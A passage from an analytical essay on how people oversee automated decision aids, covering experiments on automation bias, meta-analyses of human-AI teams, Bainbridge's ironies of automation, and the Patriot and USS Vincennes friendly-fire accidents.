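Records of which displays the pilots opened also suggest that they did not stop checking. On the San Antonio flight, where the software's proposal was poor, all 30 pilots looked at the weather radar. Of the ten who received automatic proposals, five checked the winds and eight checked the weather fronts, compared with five and ten in the group that drew its own routes. If the automatic proposal misled some of these pilots, failing to open the weather displays explains little of it.

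However, pilots can open a display without studying it, and those with software routes did less of some kinds of work. On the Portland flight, six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes worked out more than one in detail, compared with only one in ten in each of the other groups. This would be expected if people rely on the machine, but it also fits Smith's view that a ready-made answer narrows the possibilities people consider.

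In the nurse experiment, some participants saw annotations without a prediction. They had no machine answer to accept, yet the annotations affected their judgement much as the predictions did, but more weakly. Relying on the machine's answer cannot explain this effect, although some nurses may have relied on the highlighting and skipped the rest of the chart. Morey and his colleagues reject lack of effort and deliberate offloading as causes. Their follow-on analyses suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong.

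The air traffic controllers' performance also fell when the automation was imperfect, even though they distrusted it. They felt more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. But they may have formed that opinion only after it had misled them, so this is weaker evidence than the pilots' display records.

The combat identification experiment supports the explanation that people rely on the machine. Participants who knew how reliable the device was adjusted their decisions accordingly, so their reliance was partly a deliberate choice. The students looking for camouflaged soldiers also changed how much they used the detector after seeing its mistakes or learning why it made them. In both tasks, the machine's answer was one of very few clues, and deciding how much weight to give it was a large part of the work.

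Relying on the machine instead of checking the evidence probably explains more of the harm in quick detection tasks, while Smith's account probably explains more of it in planning and diagnosis, where people build a judgement from many pieces of information. Eye-tracking combined with questions afterwards could distinguish the two explanations more clearly, by showing whether participants who followed wrong advice had stopped checking or had seen and remembered the contradictory evidence.

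### How often must the advice be right?

An aid can be useful even if its mistakes do harm, provided that it is right often enough. Suppose that people working alone are right in 85 per cent of cases. With correct advice they are right in 95 per cent, and with wrong advice in only 45 per cent. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, the people using it will be right in this percentage of cases:

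95*r* + 45(1 − *r*) = 45 + 50*r*

This equals 85 when *r* is 0.8. The aid therefore helps only if it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. Correct advice adds 10 percentage points and wrong advice subtracts 40, so people need more than four pieces of correct advice for each wrong one to benefit.

Reducing the harm from wrong advice can matter more than increasing the benefit from correct advice. If people were always right when the advice was correct, the break-even point would fall from 80 to about 73 per cent. If better design or training halved the harm from wrong advice, so that people were right in 65 per cent of those cases, the break-even point would fall to about 67 per cent.

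If a crew with these success rates used the brittle machine from the earlier example of test scores, the results would be:

| Conditions | Machine alone | People with the machine | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | 97.4% | 93.7% | 85% |
| Average in wartime | 80.6% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Day of unfamiliar decoys | 40% | 65% | 85% |

In the test, the aid improves the crew's accuracy by almost nine percentage points. In war it adds almost nothing on average, and on the day of decoys it lowers their accuracy by 20 points. The machine alone would do far worse that day, so the crew are still correcting many of its mistakes. But they would be more accurate without it, and they might not know that until the day was over.

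The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If wrong advice tends to produce the worst kind of error, such as firing at an airliner, the aid has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to be worth having. The calculation also assumes that people cope with wrong advice equally well however reliable the machine usually is, which may not be true.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

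In the acceptance test, people with the machine did better than people alone but worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 real experiments and found the same pattern. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

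The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23, a small but statistically significant loss.

The experiments behind this average had very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research group tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination scored 69 per cent, which was lower than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people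 alone scored 81 per cent and the combination scored 90 per cent.

Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to ignore the machine. The nurse experiment is a reason not to rely on this, because people misjudged cases they found easy when the prediction was misleading. Both can be true, since a person may choose well between her own opinion and the machine's across a set of cases and still fail badly on a few.

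The worked example also shows that the range of machine accuracy in which people and a machine do better together than either does alone can be narrow. A machine that is right in a share *r* of cases scores 100*r* alone, while people using it score 45 + 50*r*. People using the machine outscore the machine alone only when it is right less than 90 per cent of the time, and outscore people alone only when it is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

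Newer AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The overall pattern is more believable because it is similar to the earlier results.

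Neither analysis separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so a small average loss could consist of many slight gains and a few disasters. Comparing the team with the better of people alone or the machine alone also assumes that someone knows which is better. In the worked example, the machine is better in the test and people are better in wartime, but an army has to choose before it knows which conditions it will face. It may reasonably accept a small loss in ordinary conditions if people prevent some of the machine's worst errors in unusual ones. If law or policy requires a human decision, comparing the team with people alone is more relevant.

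It is also unclear whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found that they had no significant effect on average, while the 2026 analysis found that combinations of people and AI beat people alone by more when the AI explained itself. In the commentary *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues that explanations make people defer to AI without making the team more accurate. These claims may not conflict. If an explanation makes people follow the AI more often, and the AI is usually right, they will do better than they did alone but may be no better at catching its mistakes.

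Vaccaro and her colleagues think dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having both judge the same case. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small gain over the better of the two working alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, although other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

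Ryseff makes a related proposal for military AI. A roadside-bomb detector is easiest to train to find badly hidden bombs, which soldiers already notice. He would rather have one that finds fewer bombs overall but finds those that soldiers miss. Such a detector would help even a skilled team, but the nurses' machine also had different strengths from theirs, and it still misled them on cases they could have judged correctly without it. Soldiers using Ryseff's detector would have to keep looking for obvious bombs when it reported nothing.

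## Does better automation make its failures harder to recover from?

Soldiers whose detector almost never misses a bomb have little reason to keep searching for bombs themselves, and they get little practice at it. When the detector does miss one, they may be less likely to notice than soldiers with a poorer detector. Researchers have argued for more than forty years about how general this problem is. The question is hard to settle partly because "better" automation can mean automation that fails less often or automation that does more of the work.

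### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers ran the process and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions. She identified two problems with designers trying to eliminate operators they consider unreliable. The designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running, and designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks for which they may get little support.

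Operators have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited studies of plant operators moving a process to a new setting. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly to the new level, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so experts who have spent years watching a computer may perform like beginners. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because they take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual when they are out of practice.

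The operator's knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. Like Woods, Bainbridge thought that people gain such knowledge by doing the work. The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand, and she reported concern that the new systems relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

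She thought a more serious difficulty was that operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time. A plant uses a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can, using more information, so the operator can only judge whether those decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

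Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She gives good reasons to expect recovery to get harder as automation improves, but she does not measure how much harder.

In 2017 Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, restated the problem as the "automation conundrum": as designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over when needed. Endsley puts more weight on reliability than Bainbridge, who concentrated on the tasks that automation leaves to people. When a machine seldom fails, its operators have good reason to attend to something else. The conundrum describes a tendency, so one crew's successful recovery does not refute it.

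### Attention, awareness, skill and time

Researchers often call an operator in this position "out of the loop". The phrase covers several problems that can occur separately and need different remedies.

In a lapse of vigilance, the operator fails to notice that anything is wrong. This can happen within a single watch, and Patriot crews stand long ones. Distraction can cause a lapse, as can boredom. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers*, a paper on training for partly automated cars, Casner and Hutchins (2019) note that automation sometimes made it harder for airline pilots to pay attention, often because it distracted them.

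An officer who has lost situation awareness may notice a suspicious label on an aircraft at once but not know what the aircraft has been doing or which friendly flights are nearby. Bainbridge observed that plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to build up predictions and decisions about it, and she thought that someone who had to take over quickly could act only on minimal information.

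Automation does not always make failures harder to recover from, because it can free people to study the situation, though much depends on how they use the time. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review of driving research, found that drivers who turned to other tasks had poorer situation awareness with either kind of automation than when driving manually. The reviewers noted that a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to attend to the road, while one in a highly automated car can look away for longer.

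Skill decay takes much longer, probably months or years. An officer may notice the bad label and understand the situation but still be slow to identify the aircraft by hand, because the software has done it ever since she joined the unit. Shorter watches would keep her more alert but would not restore that skill.

When automation suddenly hands over control, even an alert, informed and practised officer may have too little time to respond. Automation can make this worse by hiding a growing fault, as it did with the iced wing. Bainbridge thought people could sometimes gain time by practising responses until they could perform them without having to think. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought the machine needed a reliable automatic response. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

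### Eighteen experiments on the trade-off

More automation is expected to help while it works and do more harm when it fails. Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist, and his colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

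The experiments involved very different tasks, so the researchers could not put all the machines on one scale. Instead, they ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment, with manual work at zero. A version ranked higher if it did more within one of the four stages of automation, took on a later stage, or both. The researchers also ranked the results, counting two as different only if the difference was statistically significant.

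They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If the highest degree gives the best performance and the other two tie, two pairs agree and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

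| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The best-supported of these results is that automation helped while it worked. Situation awareness declined on average, as did performance after a breakdown, but several experiments found no effect. The workload result was borderline, and in two experiments people reported more work with more automation.

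Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. Saving a second and saving a minute count equally if both differences are statistically significant, and a real difference that a small experiment fails to detect counts as zero. The meta-analysis therefore supports a trade-off, but a commander cannot use it to estimate how many more failures his crew would miss with a more automated system.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments, including the target-pairing experiment described earlier, where the more automated version went from analysing information to choosing an action. The average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-authors concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown,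 so the second figure is weak support for setting the limit on automation exactly there. The researchers also found no medium degree of automation that gave the benefits without some of the drawbacks.

### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the 18 experiments had tested students on laboratory tasks. Only four had used anyone else, and one of those used military personnel working outside their expertise. The four had mixed results. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, air traffic controllers showed no difference on any measure, and people routing uncrewed aircraft did worse. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted the predictions for simple work but saw little evidence for them in complex workplaces. However, only the air traffic control experiment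 had measured performance after a breakdown, so the four provide little evidence about recovery either way.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran a more realistic test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews followed procedures with a computer aid at four degrees of automation, including a manual version. While they were testing the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. Later disturbances brought the same system back into use, and the crew then had to close another valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. Higher degrees of automation did not significantly affect workload or performance after the failure, and situation awareness rose instead of falling as predicted.

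Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a valve had failed in the experiment, not the computer aid. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) An aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected to measuring situation awareness by asking operators after the session how important various readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only part of the trade-off. Eight crews might also be too few to reveal a real effect. The operators had reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

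The two experimenters responded to the objection about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios. They still found no significant effect on response time or performance, although they calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed. They thought the operators' complaints might reflect unfamiliarity with the new aid. The added data are a reasonable answer on sample size, but they do not settle whether the broken valve was a fair test.

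The answer depends on what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform, and uses three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definitions. When a radar antenna breaks and the software correctly reports that it has lost its data, the crew face a problem like the stuck valve. The problem is different if the software labels an airliner hostile, because the aid itself is misleading them.

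Brittle automation often misleads its users by giving a confident wrong label. The meta-analysis measured performance after complete breakdowns, when people had to resume the task by hand. Neither it nor the valve experiment closely matches the case of a wrong label. The pilot and nurse experiments come closer, but they were not designed to compare recovery across increasingly reliable machines.

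Using professionals instead of students could change the result in either direction. Professionals know more and may recover better, but they also have skills they could lose. Research in the nuclear industry suggests that students can sometimes stand in for them. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports that suitably adapted tasks placed comparable mental demands on both groups, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked its student findings with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator. That work dealt with workload and left automation for later research, so it does not show that students recover from automation failures as professionals do.

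Tests that use realistic equipment can still be unrealistic in other ways. Experiments usually present several failures in one session, and people tend to detect the first one less well than those that follow. Crews in a simulator also know that something will probably go wrong, unlike crews on duty, who may not have seen a failure for months. A session of a few hours cannot reproduce the effects of years without practice, so the dispute over the lumberjack effect leaves Bainbridge's argument about skill decay largely untested.

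Ranking systems by degree of automation is also a problem outside the laboratory. The ranking rules cannot determine whether a missile station that identifies aircraft entirely automatically is more automated than one that only suggests identities but also recommends targets. Jamieson and Skraaning describe airlines that abandoned rigid levels of automation because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a single scale.

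Wickens and his colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis did not include real operators working in complex settings, and they call the question open. They add that aviation accident reports often mention the same problems, though these cannot show how often other crews recovered. The trade-off between better automation and recovery from its failures is well supported for laboratory tasks and plausible for military crews, but nobody has established its size outside the laboratory.

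### Fewer failures, fewer caught

Even if people recover less well when better automation fails, the better automation may still leave fewer errors. If a system fails in a share *f* of cases and operators catch a share *c* of those failures, the share of all cases that end in an uncaught failure is:

*f*(1 − *c*)

Consider two invented systems. System A fails in 10 per cent of cases and its operators catch 70 per cent of the failures, which leaves 3 per cent of cases with an uncaught failure. System B fails in only 4 per cent of cases, but its operators catch just 30 per cent of the failures, leaving 2.8 per cent. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

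| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 40 |
| Failures caught | 70 | 12 |
| Failures not caught | 30 | 28 |

Operators recover from failures far less well with B, but it still leaves slightly fewer errors uncorrected. B also interrupts the crew less, since they have to correct 12 failures instead of 70. A buyer who considered only operator recovery would choose A, while one who considered only the machine's failure rate would think B much safer than it is.

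B's advantage is small. If its failure rate rose from 4 to just over 4.3 per cent and nothing else changed, it would leave more uncaught failures than A. Unfamiliar conditions could put B much further behind. If a new kind of decoy made both systems fail in 20 per cent of cases, and operators caught the same shares of failures as before, failures would go uncaught in 6 per cent of cases with A and 14 per cent with B. This assumes that B copes with the decoy no better than A does.

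The choice also depends on how serious the uncaught failures are. If B's were on average more than about 7 per cent more harmful than A's, A would be the better choice. This could happen if B's developers had removed the common, harmless failures and left the rare, confusing ones. For example, 2 of A's 30 uncaught failures might lead the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft, compared with 5 of B's 28. An air-defence command might then reasonably use B to sort routine tracks, where most mistakes do little harm, and A for advice on whether to fire.

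## What do air-defence accidents show about brittle automation?

The US Army's Patriot missile system can run in a semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's approval for each shot, or an automatic mode, which leaves the operator only a veto. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The investigations describe trained crews using brittle automation in a war, conditions that no laboratory experiment can reproduce.

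### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who called Patriot's algorithms brittle, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down ballistic missiles.

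Once someone had authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear war fought at the edge of space, in which commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly and its software can more easily confuse them with enemy missiles.

Patriot's automatic mode was also close to all or nothing. Hawley says it had few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence how the system handles an engagement. One such point might let an operator demand another identification check before the software treats a track as hostile.

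When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. Early studies, including Hawley's, had suggested that the engagement rules were too brittle for use against aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army emerged from the war very confident in the system, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automated command and control, but he could not persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training to be more cautious. The Army then shortened crew training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers.

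### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, including how Patriot's software defined an anti-radiation missile. Patriot recognised such missiles partly by their flight profile. Its programmers had based that profile on the many types available worldwide, which made it so broad that it included a Tornado coming in to land. The board of inquiry thought they should have based it on the known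 threat from Iraq. As with the ships' guns described earlier, the rule could work exactly as written and still select a friendly target.

Patriot also checked whether the aircraft answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. The limited communications also left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

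The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and included little on false alarms. According to the British summary, the crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters for judging what the crew could have done.

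The American account was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers IFF signals, and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Both statements agree with the British findings. But transponders sometimes fail, and a safe arrangement has to allow for that. In this one, a missing reply counted as evidence of an enemy, and the crew had little other information to check it against.

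### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Units left the software in automatic mode, so the engagement process kept running, but they put their launchers on standby as the barrier to a shot. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Less than two weeks later, Patriot showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, wanted only to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so his order in effect gave them permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under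 pressure.

The interceptor was a type that uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. The seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, because the board decided he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee after learning what it was. He argues that the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

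The board could be right that the evidence existed and still be unfair to the director. He had to find it among the other information on his displays, within the missile's flight time, while believing that a ballistic missile was coming. If he had stopped the interceptor and the threat had been real, he might have left soldiers unprotected. A fairer test would be to show the same displays to other officers who did not know the outcome, mix in cases where the missile was real, and count how many officers stopped the engagements that should have been stopped.

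The Army later gave Patriot a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. Hawley describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as a step back from fully automated engagement. Weapon Safe separates preparing a launcher from agreeing to fire, whereas one order did both on the night the F/A-18 was lost.

### Two errors in 11 engagements

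US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine of these destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, giving the 18 per cent fratricide rate that Hawley and others quote.

Eleven engagements is a small sample. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because the engagements were not independent. They took place in one war, with similar software and training, and the Army changed its procedures after the first accident.

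Eleven engagements are still enough to make a very low error rate unlikely. If the true rate had been 1 per cent, two or more mistakes would have occurred in only about one in 200 such samples. This supports the Army's decision to investigate and is a strong reason not to tell crews to trust the system without question.

The share of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes is a much poorer measure of the danger to a friendly pilot, because it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had destroyed 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 per cent, but just as many friendly airmen would have died. A pilot would want to know how often Patriot fired on friendly aircraft per flight through its coverage, which a list of engagements cannot show because it omits the flights that passed safely.

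The rate also combines different kinds of error. Patriot engaged ten targets as ballistic missiles, and one was not a ballistic missile. It engaged only one target as an anti-radiation missile, and that was the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate for anti-radiation missiles, but it is a good reason not to assume that Patriot's success against ballistic missiles extended to them.

The number of friendly-fire incidents depends on the definition. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. In the third, two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Patriot did not fire, so the case counts as a dangerous encounter but not as a mistaken launch.

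### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defence, asked researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate it.

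They traced the accidents partly to "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated what they could and expected operators to handle the rest. Nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. This is very close to Bainbridge's complaint about the arbitrary collection of tasks that automation leaves behind. The team also found automation bias among the crews, but considered it a predictable result of their training and of a command culture that encouraged trust in the machine.

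The most damaging evidence came from before the war, when operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and operator training and procedures did not mention it. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the software's errors, but never tested that assumption.

The Army's board of inquiry also criticised the training's emphasis on "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director. If the Army had prepared its crews so poorly, it was at least partly responsible for his failure to stop the engagement.

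Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the operators have the authority to stop it but don't know enough to tell when they should. He also criticises his own profession. For 20 years, specialists in MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, had concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires while Patriot operators were becoming supervisors of a machine. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training matters for someone to fix later.

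His account has weaknesses as evidence. He had been warning the Army for years, and he quotes phrases from inquiry reports that remain classified, so outsiders cannot check their context. He describes the fratricides as "incidents waiting to happen", which could be hindsight. His 1992 paper partly counters this, since a technical specialist on the investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But a general warning about automation could fit many accidents, and it does not show that these two were inevitable.

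Hawley reports stronger evidence from later tests. When the Army tried out upgraded Patriot software after the war, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent, so the accidents of 2003 were probably not just bad luck. However, the crews in those trials had also fallen short of their training goals, so the results cannot show how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the operators' training.

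### USS *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* accident is unusual because investigators could compare the crew's memories with a recording of what their equipment was doing. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

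The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar and identification data and the operators' button presses on tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared these recordings with what the crew had told one another and their captain.

| | Aegis recording | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | Aegis could not identify it | Iranian F-14 fighter |
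| IFF signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 13,500 feet | Descending as it approached |
| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor | Turning off its route to attack |

The report of an F-14 probably had a technical origin. When the airliner took off, an operator aimed a separate IFF interrogator at the area around Bandar Abbas. The interrogator accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not update automatically as the aircraft moved. He received a military code once. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. If so, the equipment detected a real signal and the operator attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

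The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer who made them had a console that would have shown the altitude rising. A medical team suggested the cause was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way rejects or misreads information that does not fit. The captain's main adviser on air threats accepted the reports and passed them on without checking his own console, which also showed the correct altitude. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude, and he had less than a minute to make his final decision.

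Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have been decisive, since the aircraft was approaching during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. Both judged the captain's decision reasonable given what he knew.

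Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended work on its displays so that the large screen would show the captain vital information, such as whether an aircraft was climbing. A combat system can therefore meet its specification and still leave its users badly informed. Judged as a whole, the joint system of crew and machine failed even though the radar data were accurate.

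This makes *Vincennes* a poor example of brittleness in the narrow sense of software that gives a confident wrong answer. Jatho and Kroll's explanation, described earlier, that Aegis gave the airliner's old track number to another aircraft, would give the machine a larger role in the error. But that explanation comes from a later reconstruction, and Ding treats it as possible but unproven. Someone may instead have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance from the ship for its altitude.

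### Did the trouble start with the software's development?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that most explanations of these accidents start too late, when a system is already in service. He looks at how the armed forces bought the system and how contractors wrote its software. Two familiar theories concentrate instead on how people run it. According to the first, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. According to the second, organisations can prevent accidents with experienced staff and a culture of learning from mistakes.

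The contractors mostly used the waterfall model, in which they agreed the requirements first, then designed, built, tested and delivered the software in that order. Operators had little say until the tests, when changes were expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents in several ways. Designers produce confusing displays because they do not know how crews work, and they miss dangers that operators would have pointed out. When tests do reveal a fault, it is often too late to redesign the system.

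Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he recalled screaming at his boss about it. Without one, operators had to work out the trend by comparing successive altitudes. Jaffe said the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. His proposal closely resembles the change Crowe recommended after 290 people had died, although nobody can know whether a crew that overlooked the altitude figures would have noticed a new indicator.

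Ding's argument also fits much of the Patriot evidence. If developers had worked more closely with operators, they might have let operators narrow the definition of an anti-radiation missile to suit the local threat, and might have noticed how little influence the automatic mode gave the crew. Hawley blames the acquisition process. He told Ding that developers consider a system finished when that process ends, whether or not its users are equipped to use it. But Ding relies heavily on Hawley for his account of Patriot, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

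They differ more over what a better crew could have done. Ding thinks even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to correct Patriot's identification errors. Hawley thinks expertise was essential, and the British inquiry partly supports him. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have avoided the accident by waiting, but the Army had trained them to fire early. Better training might well have saved the aircraft if the crew really had a minute, but Ding's view is more convincing if they had less than 10 seconds.

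Some causes of the Tornado's loss had little to do with software development. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived on time, and the aircraft's transponder was faulty. The Army could also have taught crews about the known classification errors without changing any code. Similarly, a restart would have cleared the clock error at Dhahran, although Ding cites that error as a failure of communication between users and developers.

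The F/A-18 case raises a different problem for Ding's argument. He explains that Patriot radars close to each other could create false missile tracks when following the same aircraft, and he accepts that developers would have struggled to predict this. Earlier contact with operators might have exposed the danger of an order that meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another, but it might not have prevented the false track.

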